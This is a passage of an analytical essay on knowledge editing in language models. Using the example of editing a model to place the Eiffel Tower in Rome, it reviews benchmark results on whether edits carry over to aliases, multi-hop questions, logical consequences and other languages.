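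An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome could be an update or a revision. If somebody moved the tower last year, old photographs of it in Paris are genuine. If it has always been in Rome, those photographs need another explanation. With some facts, only revision makes sense. Li and colleagues edited models to answer that cricket originated in Australia, and a sport's place of origin can't change. Their edited model therefore gave the discovery of documents from the 1790s that described cricket in Australia as the reason for its answer.

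### What an edit request leaves out

Hase and colleagues raise three problems that make it hard to say what an edited model should answer.

The problem of many possible worlds is that a new fact can be true in several ways. If you learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but it isn't clear which of these worlds that is. So it isn't obvious what probability an edited model should assign to "Obama is American". Denials raise the same problem. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the prime minister lives instead. The Eiffel Tower edit does specify a new city, but not how the tower got there or what is now in its old place.

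The problem of background beliefs is that two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. How much support it gives depends on how many objects you think you have yet to see. If the apple was the last object and every raven you saw was black, you can be certain that all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence.

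What should follow from an edit depends on the model's other beliefs. If a model wrongly placed Rome in France before an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it would be consistent in saying afterwards that the tower was in France. An experimenter who hadn't checked where the model placed Rome would record this as a failure to draw the consequence. Hase and colleagues recommend testing a model's background beliefs first, and knew of no earlier work on editing that did so. For their own experiment, they trained a model on a partly artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers.

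An edit request also lacks context, since it comes with no source or conversation. "Half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" could be true or false depending on whether it counts someone with $20 left after expenses, and two speakers may have already agreed on that. A model should perhaps also resist a claim from an untrustworthy source.

For the same reason, we can't tell from an edit request whether it reports a fact or introduces a new use of a name. If engineers rebuilt Gustave Eiffel's tower beside the Tiber, a journalist could report that "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A developer who gave that name to her new building there could write the same sentence. A knowledge-editing method would turn the sentence into the same triple in both cases, so neither interpretation of the request is a mistake.

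### What each interpretation predicts

The table lists four things the edit might have done and the answers that should follow from each. The Champ de Mars is the park in Paris where the Eiffel Tower stands.

| What the edit did | Country of "the Eiffel Tower" | Location of "la tour Eiffel" | Location of "the tower built for the 1889 Paris exhibition" | Height and builder of "the Eiffel Tower" | What stands on the Champ de Mars |
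|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower was moved to Rome | Italy | Rome | Rome | Unchanged | No longer the tower |
| The tower was always in Rome | Italy | Rome | Depends on what is held fixed | Unchanged | Never the tower |
| The name now belongs to a different tower in Rome | Italy | Paris, unless the French name changed too | Paris | Those of the Roman tower | The iron tower, but not under that name |
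| Only the words "Eiffel Tower" are linked to "Rome" | France | Paris | Paris | Unchanged | The Eiffel Tower |

If the tower moved to Rome, it is in Italy, because Rome is. The French name and the description refer to the same iron structure, so asking where either one is should also get the answer "Rome." The description still fits because moving a tower doesn't change what it was built for. The move doesn't change who built it either, and its height should be the same if it was reassembled properly. The Champ de Mars has lost its tower, but the edit doesn't specify what replaced it.

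If the tower was always in Rome, the country and the answer under the French name are the same as if it had moved there, and we still have no reason to change the height or the builder. The description is harder. If we keep the fact that Eiffel built his tower for the exhibition, the answer is Rome, and we have to explain why the organisers wanted a tower in another country. If we instead keep the fact that the exhibition's tower was in Paris, the description fits some other tower, or none. The Eiffel Tower never stood on the Champ de Mars, but a different tower might have, which would explain photographs of one there. We can distinguish this case from a recent move more simply by asking where the Eiffel Tower was in 1900, since the answer would be Paris only if it had moved.

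If the name now belongs to a different tower, "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" is a question about that tower, so the answer is Italy. The French name is a separate expression, so reassigning the English name need not change what it refers to. The description doesn't contain the name, so it still refers to the iron tower in Paris. When asked about "the Eiffel Tower", the model should give the height and builder of the Roman tower, or answer that it doesn't have that information, and it should not name Gustave Eiffel's company as the builder. The iron tower is still on the Champ de Mars, but the model must refer to it differently in English.

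If the edit only linked one string of words to another, the model would answer "Rome" when a prompt contains "Eiffel Tower" and asks for a city. It would still give the same country, height and builder for the tower, and its answers would not change when a prompt uses the tower's French name or a description of it. The model would name the Eiffel Tower when asked about the Champ de Mars, but it might then add that the tower is in Rome, because its own answer has put the name into the text.

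Checking whether the country also changes is the weakest of these tests. An edit that makes "Rome" more likely may also make "Italy" more likely by association, without any inference. For example, when Friedman and Song edited Gemma-2-2B, features for Roman antiquity and the papacy became active along with the new answer.

The first two rows are versions of the belief reading, and the third is the meaning reading. In the fourth row, the model has kept its old belief and gained a verbal habit. If the no-content reading is right, the model's answers should fit none of the rows, even allowing for some mistakes.

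The table gives the answers that ought to follow, but believers often miss what follows from their beliefs. A model could believe that the tower had moved and still answer "Paris" to the question about the 1889 exhibition because it failed to make the connection. So "Paris" is only weak evidence that the name has a new meaning. "Rome" would be stronger evidence against a new meaning, since giving the name to another tower is no reason to change an answer about the tower from the exhibition.

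### When the right answer counts as damage

The old height and builder are the right answers in every row of the table except the one where "Eiffel Tower" has become the name of a different tower. In that row, almost everything the model says using that name should change, but editing benchmarks count such changes as errors.

Cohen and colleagues created RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of edits. One test, relation specificity, requires other facts about the subject to stay the same. After an edit to the siblings of the singer Prince, for example, the model should still name the same mother. In the equivalent test for the Eiffel Tower, the model would have to give the same height and builder as before the edit, so a model that had fully adopted the new use of the name would fail. Another test requires the edit to carry over to the subject's other names, such as "Prince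 Roger Nelson". A model that had reassigned the name could fail this test too, because giving one of a thing's names to something else doesn't affect its other names.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* makes the same assumption in its scoring. It divides the facts around an edit into those that should change and those that should stay. If a model correctly answered a question about a fact in the second group before the edit, any different answer afterward counts as harmful. On RippleEdits, typical editing methods produced the desired change in an average of 62.53% of the first group and a harmful change in 64.74% of the second.

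This is a sensible way to score a practical tool, since someone who updates a footballer's club wants his birthplace left alone. But a model in which a name has taken on a new meaning would score badly, and so would one that the edit has simply damaged. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the wrong answers agree with one another. If the name now refers to a different tower, in Rome, the new height, builder and date should all belong to that tower, whereas there is no reason to expect wrong answers caused only by damage to describe any one tower.

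## Which consequences does the model draw after an edit?

Edited models draw some consequences of a new fact almost every time and others hardly ever. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model will usually name that sibling when asked about the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson, his full name. It will often fail to infer that Prince is now the new sibling's sibling. The edit doesn't cause every failure of this kind, because the model already failed to draw some of these inferences before the edit.

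### Tests of related facts

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. For 54 relations, they wrote rules by hand to work out which other facts an edit should change. They illustrate their six kinds of test with an edit that makes someone called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

- Logical generalisation: Prince should now be a sibling of Carminowe.
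- Composition from the edited subject: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's profession.
- Composition towards the edited subject: Carminowe should be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Rogers Nelson should have the same new sibling.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

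Cohen and colleagues counted a test only if the model answered a direct question about the edited fact correctly after the edit and had known the other relevant facts beforehand. After an edit that gave someone a new mother, for example, they asked about the person's new siblings only if the model could already name the mother's other children. For GPT-2, these conditions left only 29% of the questions about recently added facts and 71% of those about popular subjects. For the much larger GPT-3, the figures were 55% and 94%.

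"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" (2023) tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. When a question used another name for the edited subject, at least 86.8% of answers were right in every setting, but other results varied widely. After ROME edits, GPT-J passed 53.8% of the logical tests for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. ROME also worked better on larger models.

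When an edited model failed, it usually gave something other than its old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on Meta's LLaMA model and found the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45%, the model declined to answer, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the remaining 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. If an edit only tied the words "Eiffel Tower" to the word "Rome", one would expect the old answers to appear much more often.

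A benchmark's rules determine which consequences it covers, and nobody can write rules for everything that follows from a fact. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) automates part of the work by building a network of facts around the entities named in existing test questions, then deriving new questions from logical rules that hold in that network.

### Questions that take several steps

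*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that combine two or more facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer to the question of who is married to the British prime minister. It has to connect the office to Sunak, and then Sunak to his wife. The longest questions take four steps.

The unedited GPT-J could recall every individual fact the questions relied on, but it answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. After ROME edits, it answered 7.4% of the revised questions correctly.

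These figures come from a corrected version of the data. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that, in the usual subset of 3,000 questions, the edits for one question could change the right answer to another. For example, one question might need an edit that moves a company's headquarters to Lyon, while another relies on the company's real address. If both sets of edits are applied together, the recorded answer to the second question is wrong. This problem affected 998 of the 3,000 answers. *MQuAKE* issued corrected data in September 2024, and *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) published a further correction.

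The conflicts matter only when edits for different questions are applied at the same time. As *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes, an experimenter can use the benchmark to edit the model for one question at a time, which takes at most four edits, or insert the edits for up to 3,000 questions at once. Older results from large batches are therefore more suspect than results from single questions.

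*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* also offers an explanation for why multi-step questions are hard for edited models. It reports that models answer single-step questions using feed-forward networks in shallow layers. In later steps of a longer question, the prompt doesn't name the subject, so the model has to work out the subject and then retrieve facts about it from deeper layers. Standard edits leave those deeper layers unchanged.

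When asked "Where is the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company?", a model may work out that this is the Eiffel Tower, but only after the layer where ROME would have replaced "Paris" with "Rome". The question "Who is the mayor of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" should be easier because it names the tower, so the edit can take effect immediately.

A proper test has to separate questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes later. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J on 240 questions in which the edited fact supplies the first step and 359 in which it supplies the second. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full question separately, which matters because a model that can no longer recall the unedited fact will fail the full question even if it can still combine facts.

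### The picture in 2026

Newer methods insert facts more reliably, but they have improved less at handling the consequences. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, from June 2026, reports the averages of about 63% for wanted changes and 65% for harmful ones. Wanted changes ranged from 58% with MEMIT to 68% with GLAME, which uses a network of related facts to plan each edit. GLAME also caused the fewest harmful changes, at 54%, while AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, caused the most, at 71%.

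Those averages are less general than they look, because they all come from GPT-J and from lists of related facts that the researchers built themselves for each edit, although the edits came from RippleEdits. The damage figure may also understate what the model lost, because it is a share of all the facts that should have stayed the same, including any the model never knew.

Results on the benchmark's separate tests vary more. Cao and colleagues used 120 edits about popular subjects. After edits with ROME, Llama 2 gave the new answer to the direct question 99% of the time, but correctly answered only 4% of questions that led to the edited subject through another fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) applied MEMIT to two ordinary language models for comparison with diffusion models, its main subject. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

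| Test | GPT-2 with ROME (Cohen and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B with ROME (Cao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B with MEMIT (Park and Jo) | Qwen2.5 7B with MEMIT (Park and Jo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 27 | – | 19 | 6 |
| Composition from the edited subject | 38 | 20 | 45 | 39 |
| Composition towards the edited subject | 38 | 4 | – | – |
| Subject aliasing | 87 or more | 73 | 100 | 100 |
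| Relation specificity | 38 | 53 | 65 | 41 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Park and Jo scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, which was 44 out of 100 for Llama 3 and 99 out of 100 for Qwen2.5. Results also conflict for questions that lead towards the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL edited with ROME answered 38% of them, while Cao and colleagues got 0% with the same model and method. The difference probably comes from how they chose and scored the questions. It would be rash to rely heavily on any single figure.

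Still, the order is fairly stable. Aliases come out far ahead, and logical generalisation does badly in every column that includes it.

### A made-up world with exact answers

For most real facts, nobody can say exactly how much an edit should change a related belief. For example, if a new source says that someone went to a school of architecture, it becomes more likely that she is an architect, but we don't know by how much. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the answer.

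The researchers took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others, using five pairs of relations. For example, where someone studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. From 100,000 facts, they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens of simple sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They added some noise, so at least six of the ten plain sentences about each fact gave the main answer, but others sometimes gave a different one. Other sentences called a claim true or false, or used "and", "or" and "not".

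They then trained a small language model (83 million parameters) for about five passes through this corpus. It memorised more than 90% of the facts.

For the standard of comparison, they used a Bayesian model, which keeps count of the evidence and computes exact probabilities from it. For a basic fact, such as a person's school, the probability of an answer o is

p(o) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ(1 + n)

Here n(o) is the number of times the corpus gave that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For a dependent fact, such as occupation, the model averages over the schools the person may have attended:

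p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

An edit counts as new evidence about the school. The researchers gave it either the weight of 1,000 observations or just enough weight to make the new answer at least 95% probable.

Suppose 80% of one school's graduates are architects, but only 10% of another's. If there is a 90% chance that Green attended the first school and a 10% chance that he attended the second, the probability that he is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If an edit raises the probability that he attended the second school to 95%, the probability that he is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.14.

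Hase and colleagues edited the language model with LoRA, a form of further training, rather than with ROME. They limited LoRA to a rank-one change to each matrix, the same form as ROME's changes. Earlier studies had found this method competitive with ROME. About half of the 5,000 test cases confirmed what the corpus said, and the rest contradicted it.

Every edit succeeded, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. Before the edit, it had answered 97% of these questions correctly. The average error in the probabilities it assigned to those answers rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so the edit hadn't damaged the model as a whole.

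In one case, the researchers edited a language model to change Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University. The model then gave that school when asked where she had studied, but it did not accept a sentence saying that this claim "is true". In the world the researchers used, the edit should also have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change.

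Across all the edits, including those that left the correct dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell less, from 93% to 76%. This fits a model that mostly keeps its old answers about dependent facts, whether or not the edit should change them.

### Did the unedited model draw the inference?

When a model fails to draw a consequence after an edit, the failure shows that the edit broke a connection only if the model made that connection before. This experiment illustrates the problem because the model was already bad at logic before the edit.

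Hase and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities violated simple rules, such as that the probability of "not A" must be one minus the probability of A. A score of zero would mean no violation. For "not", the score was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after. For "and" it was 0.34 both times, and for "or" 0.21 both times. The model had memorised sentences containing these words but seems not to have learned what the words do. Measuring only the edited model would have made these scores look like damage from the edits.

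Consistency between a claim and the statement that the claim is true got worse, from 0.40 to 0.52 (where higher is worse), though 0.40 is already a poor score.

The 1% result also needs scrutiny, because the model may never have inferred people's occupations from their schools. The corpus stated each person's occupation directly, several times, so the model could have memorised the schools and the occupations as separate facts. Its 97% accuracy before the edit would then reflect memorisation rather than inference. One could test this by leaving some people's occupations out of the corpus and checking whether the unedited model guesses "architect" for someone who studied at a school of architecture. If it doesn't, the model wasn't making the inference before the edit, so the edit can't have stopped it.

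The filter in RippleEdits also doesn't show whether a model infers one fact from another. A model may have learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France from thousands of statements in its training text, and may also have learned that Paris is in France, without ever inferring the tower's country from its city. If an edit changes the city and the country stays the same, the model may simply have stored the two facts separately.

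This suggests comparing the edited GPT-J's 7.4% in *MQuAKE* with the unedited model's 40.5% on questions whose individual facts it knew, rather than with a perfect score. The edit lowered accuracy, but most of the gap between 7.4% and 100% existed before it. Even the 40.5% may overstate how often GPT-J combined facts, because some of the answers could have appeared directly in its training text. GPT-J is also a small model from 2021, so its poor performance on two-step inference without written steps is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

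Another control is to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. If the model then draws the consequence, it is capable of the inference, and its failure after a weight edit needs another explanation. Cohen and colleagues tried this by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. For popular subjects, LLaMA passed 57.2% of the logical tests this way, compared with 22.0% after a ROME edit. For recently added facts, it correctly answered 74.8% of questions that combined the edited fact with another fact about its new object, compared with 47.8% after a ROME edit.

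So when the edit was made through the prompt, LLaMA could draw at least some of the consequences that it missed after a weight edit. The comparison is rough, because each method was scored only on the edits that had worked with it. The wording of the prompt also seems to matter a lot. When Cao and colleagues edited through the prompt with a different method, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 93% of direct questions but to only 6% of questions that went on from the edited subject to another fact.

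### Learning a fact in one direction

Even an unedited language model can learn "A is B" without learning "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on many sentences that begin with a novelist's name and end with the title of her book may complete such sentences perfectly but be unable to name the author when a question begins with the title.

Weight edits have the same limitation. Cohen and colleagues' logical tests include reversal, for example that anyone who is Prince's sibling has Prince as a sibling. Their logical score combines reversal with other rules, such as the rule that siblings have the same mother. Many of the questions in these tests begin with a name other than the edited one, such as "Carminowe", and so produce a key that the edit may barely affect.

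Given the reversal curse, such a failure may not be a result of the edit. If the unedited model learned that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling from some sentences, and that Prince is Tyka Nelson's sibling from others, it may never have inferred either fact from the other. An edit that changes only one of them then adds a fact much as training did. A person who reasoned like this would be very odd, but we couldn't say that learning about Carminowe had made her so.

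### Does written reasoning bring the consequences back?

An edited model does better when it writes out its reasoning, but it doesn't fully recover. In *MQuAKE*, GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits rose from 7.4% to 19.9% when it wrote out intermediate steps, which was still less than half the unedited model's accuracy.

The improvement makes sense given how the edits work. Once the model has written "The most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company is the Eiffel Tower", it can process the tower's name from the first layer when it gives the location. The name then passes through the edited layer, where the edit can take effect. These two steps are easier for the model than answering without writing the name, which requires it to use the edited fact deep inside the network.

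Generating text also gives a model more chances to revert to the old facts. When Li and colleagues forced an unedited model to begin with a new answer and then continue, the model contradicted that answer at least once for nearly all the facts they tried. Editing the weights should make this less likely, but the network can still contain the old fact, and a single step that relies on it can invalidate a chain of reasoning. *DeepEdit* addresses this by constraining the text a model writes while it reasons.

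People also need time to see what follows from something they have just learned. If you heard that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, you might not think about the mayor of Rome's new responsibilities until someone asked. So an edited model could have a new belief even if it reaches the right conclusion only when it writes out its reasoning. It is harder to say that the model has a new belief when it writes out the relevant facts and still gets the conclusion wrong.

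### Methods that aim at the consequences

Several recent methods try to make an edit also change related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* mentions ChainEdit, which follows logical rules from the edited fact to others, and PropMEND, which trains a second network to produce weight changes that carry over to related facts. It also introduces JNO. Before each edit, JNO uses rules to list the related facts that should change and those that should stay the same. It then plans changes for the whole group together, and cancels the edit if the plan seems unlikely to produce the right answers.

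On Llama 3, JNO passed 72.1% of the logical tests. The best competing method passed 63.1%, and AlphaEdit passed 60.5%. JNO also left 72.4% of the subject's other facts intact, compared with 58.7% for its best competitor, but its success rate on the edited facts was slightly lower, at 96.2% compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit.

This is useful progress for anyone who wants an up-to-date model, but it is much weaker evidence that the model draws consequences. JNO edits in the related facts along with the new one, and in this comparison the competing methods got them too. A model may therefore do well on those facts without being able to infer others. The researchers acknowledge that their lists can't guarantee the right answer about facts they leave out, and that holding back some related facts would give a stronger test.

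Cao and colleagues' method, MEGA, alters the model's internal activity in middle and later layers while it answers, without changing the weights. On questions that led to the edited subject through another fact, it raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0% with ROME to 45%, and Llama 2's from 4% to 25%. An edit in early layers comes too soon for these questions, so it is encouraging that a change later in the network helps.

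However, MEGA did worse than ROME on three measures with Llama 2. Success on the direct question was 82%, compared with 99% for ROME. Accuracy was 33% rather than 53% on the subject's other facts, and 7% rather than 20% on questions that went on from the edited subject. MEGA also relies on a separate detector to decide whether a question falls within the scope of the edit, so part of recognising a consequence may happen outside the model.

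### Do the failures follow the line between meaning and belief?

The results so far don't divide into meaning-constitutive inferences on one side and ordinary ones on the other.

Suppose a model is edited to say that Carminowe is Prince's sibling. The inference to "Prince is Carminowe's sibling" looks as meaning-constitutive as any, since someone who accepted the first sentence and denied the second would seem not to mean sibling by "sibling". Inferring the profession of Prince's sibling, by contrast, requires an ordinary fact about what Carminowe did for a living. Yet Park and Jo found that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored much lower on the logical tests (19% and 6%) than on questions that go from the edited subject to some further fact (45% and 39%). Scores were highest on the tests involving aliases, which depend only on biographical facts, such as Prince's full name being Prince Rogers Nelson.

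The edited model also fails to make ordinary inferences that don't follow from the meanings of words. For example, the meaning of "educated at" doesn't imply that a graduate of San Salvador University is a politician, and Hase and colleagues found that the model drew conclusions of this sort 1% of the time. But it also failed to infer from a claim that the claim is true, which requires little more than the meaning of "true".

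Failing the sibling test seems to be weak evidence that a model doesn't mean sibling by "sibling", because the failures depend on whom the question is about. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, it gave ten times as many correct answers to logical questions about random subjects as about popular ones. The two sets involve somewhat different relations, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it would be strange if what GPT-J meant by "sibling" depended on how famous the siblings were.

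A better predictor seems to be whether the model uses the edited fact to work out the consequence. To answer a question about the profession of Prince's sibling, it probably has to retrieve the sibling first, and an edit to "Prince" can change what it retrieves. If it has memorised Grace Stone Coates's occupation, it can answer without retrieving her school. This might also explain why popular subjects are harder, since they appear more often in its training data and it is more likely to have stored the consequences separately. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that an edit to a popular subject has more consequences to get right.

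On this account, whether an inference fails depends on how the model stores and retrieves the answer, and the same inference can succeed for one subject and fail for another. The distinction between meaning-constitutive and ordinary inferences is about what a speaker must be disposed to infer for any subject. The pattern of failures is therefore not evidence for drawing that distinction in one place rather than another.

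## Does the edit attach to the name or to the thing?

If an edit makes a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should also answer "Rome" when asked about the tower by other names or descriptions, provided it knows what they refer to. If the edit affects only the words "Eiffel Tower", the model should still answer "Paris" to those questions.

If the edit also changed the model's answers when the tower was called by other names, that would be evidence against the edit having changed only the meaning of one word. The edit could still have changed a meaning rather than a belief, because the model might use a single concept of the tower for all its names. Changing what that concept means would affect the answers under every name, just as a new belief would.

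### Cheese, cheddar and fromage

Soon after Meng and colleagues published ROME, Jacques Thibodeau ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 and GPT-J and described them in the LessWrong post about the Eiffel Tower edit. In one test, he edited a model to say that cheese comes from cow's dung instead of milk. The model's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, didn't change. This is consistent with the edit attaching to the word "cheese" rather than to cheese itself, but it is weak evidence, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English text and may not have known what "fromage" means.

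The edit did affect other English words. Thibodeau edited "cheese", "cheddar", "feta" and similar words one at a time, and measured how each edit changed the model's answers about all of them. Editing "cheese" made "milk" about 3,400 times less probable as the answer for cheese, and also less probable for the other words. In that test, "milk" was still more probable than the new answer for the other cheeses, but with some other wordings of the edit it wasn't.

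The edit to "cheese" also changed the answers about cheddar, and the edit to "cheddar" changed the answers about cheese even more than the answers about cheddar. A new belief could explain the first result, because someone who came to believe that cheese comes from dung would conclude that cheddar, a kind of cheese, does too. It would not explain the second, because a discovery about cheddar is no reason to change one's mind about cheese in general. Similar keys share an edit whatever the logical relation between the words, which would explain both results. Thibodeau warned that the results varied with the prompt and that it would be easy to read too much into them.

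Another edit seemed to have no effect when the prompt described a person without naming her. Thibodeau edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model answered "English" when the prompt named her, but "French", as before the edit, when the prompt referred to her only by one of her films. The model may never have identified the actress, and may have answered "French" based on the film alone. Or it may have identified her too late in the network for the edit to take effect.

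### Other names in the same language

ROME and MEMIT depend heavily on the subject's name. *Everything is Editable* (2024) compares edits at the last token of the name with edits at the last token of the whole question. Moving ROME's edit from the name to the end of the question reduced the model's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy on paraphrases also fell, from 64.3% to 27.1%. Ordinary paraphrases keep the name and change the words around it, so success on them doesn't show that the edit would work with a different name for the same subject.

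Cohen and colleagues reported high alias scores, which suggest that edits often still hold when the subject is called by another name. This is evidence against the idea that an edit gives one word a new meaning, since that would change the answers about "Prince" but not those about "Prince Rogers Nelson".

But that example also shows a weakness of the test, because the longer name contains the shorter one. The aliases come from Wikidata, and the published scores average over all of them, so they don't show how well edits carry over to names with no words in common. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" would be a harder test than "Prince" and "Prince Rogers Nelson".

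Cao and colleagues got lower scores on the same benchmark, especially with GPT-2 XL. After ROME edits, that model gave the new answer to 96% of direct questions but only 53% of questions that used an alias. After MEMIT edits, it gave the new answer to only 22% of alias questions, but the edits often failed under the original name too, with 55% on direct questions. On Llama 2, MEMIT scored 79% on alias questions, slightly higher than ROME. Cohen and colleagues filtered their edits and questions, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies' scores.

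With IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt along with some worked examples, Llama 2 answered most direct questions correctly but only 5% of questions that used an alias for the subject. IKE doesn't change the model's weights, so a high failure rate on aliases doesn't by itself show that a method has changed a word's meaning. The worked examples may have taught the model to apply the new fact too narrowly. When Cohen and colleagues put new facts in the prompt in a simpler way, GPT-3 passed every alias test.

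### Other languages

A translated name often has no words in common with the original, so translation should make a better test. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited models in English and then questioned them in four other languages. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. After AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

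The lower figures may still overstate the method's success. If a model had only weakly learned the old answer in Urdu, the new answer could easily have been more probable than the old one even before the edit. The measure also gives some odd results, such as ROME's English edits scoring 72.6% in German but only 50.8% in English.

German is also the only one of the four languages written in the Latin alphabet. Its name for the Eiffel Tower, "Eiffelturm", contains "Eiffel", while the Hindi, Urdu and Chinese names look nothing like the English one. Verma and colleagues relate the differences in results mainly to how much the languages differ in structure, but they also cite earlier work in which edits carried over better between languages that share a script. Success in German could therefore be another case of overlapping names.

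The arithmetic of ROME allows a more exact account of what goes wrong. Let r₁ be the correction that an English edit makes, and r₂ the correction that an edit made directly in German would have made. A German prompt receives only a share α of r₁, where α measures how similar the German key is to the English one. The shortfall is r₂ − αr₁. Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part that points in the same direction as r₁, which is γr₁ for some number γ, and a part r⊥ at right angles to it. The squared shortfall, relative to the size of the English correction, is then

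(γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

For German at layer 20, α was 0.212, γ was 0.470 and |r⊥| / |r₁| was 0.913. The two terms come to about 0.07 and 0.83. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from a difference in direction, which passing on more of the English correction wouldn't remove.

Verma and colleagues checked this by training the model to give the same fact similar internal states in different languages. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but the success rate rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. For German, α rose to 0.858 and the success rate fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. The success rate rose by about 13 points for Urdu and about 6 points for Chinese.

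This doesn't show that the model stores facts separately for each language. An English edit has to make the model produce "Rome", while a Hindi edit has to make it produce a different word in a different script, so the two corrections might differ even if both languages drew on the same knowledge of the tower. Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared representations.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, went further and gave one fact different values in Chinese and English. The edited model then gave a different answer in each language. Their main tests used 1,010 facts written first in Chinese and then in English. After 1,000 English edits with MEMIT, Llama3-8B scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese. After 1,000 Chinese edits, it scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English.

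The 44.4% probably doesn't show partial transfer. Hu and colleagues scored individual tokens of the answer, and a model can get some of those right without having learned the new fact. PMET, a method that mostly failed on this model, still scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in. So MEMIT's edits seem to have had almost no effect in the other language.

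Some evidence points the other way. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that English edits can carry over to other languages with LangEdit, a method designed for multilingual editing. In its example, an edit makes the astronomer Carl Sagan a former employee of the BBC, and the model is then asked in Spanish where he worked. The edit succeeds on the Spanish question, but "Carl Sagan" is the same in both languages, so the example doesn't test whether an edit still applies when the person is called by a different name.

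### Edits that follow the rest of the sentence

An edit can also affect questions that share neither the name nor the subject with it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and then tested the model on unrelated facts. They asked for each fact in two ways, once using the edit's sentence with a different subject and once in quite different words. If the edit used "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a question about Big Ben could read "Big Ben is located in the city of" or "Visitors to Big Ben will find themselves in".

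None of these answers should have changed, but the model's most probable next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edit and 49.3% of the reworded ones. Tokens from the new answers appeared among the model's hundred most probable continuations about twice as often when the prompt was worded like the edit (14.2% against 7.2%).

About half of the answers changed even when the wording was different, so the difference between the two forms is modest compared with the damage to both. But the damage was worse with the familiar wording, which neither a new belief about the Eiffel Tower nor a new meaning for its name would explain. When an edited model answers "Rome" for the tower under a new name, it is therefore worth checking whether it also answers "Rome" when Big Ben is put in the same sentence.

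### A photograph with the wrong name

The edits discussed so far targeted facts about a subject. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies edits meant to change reference itself, in this case who or what a model identifies in a picture. It uses vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector converts them into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer.

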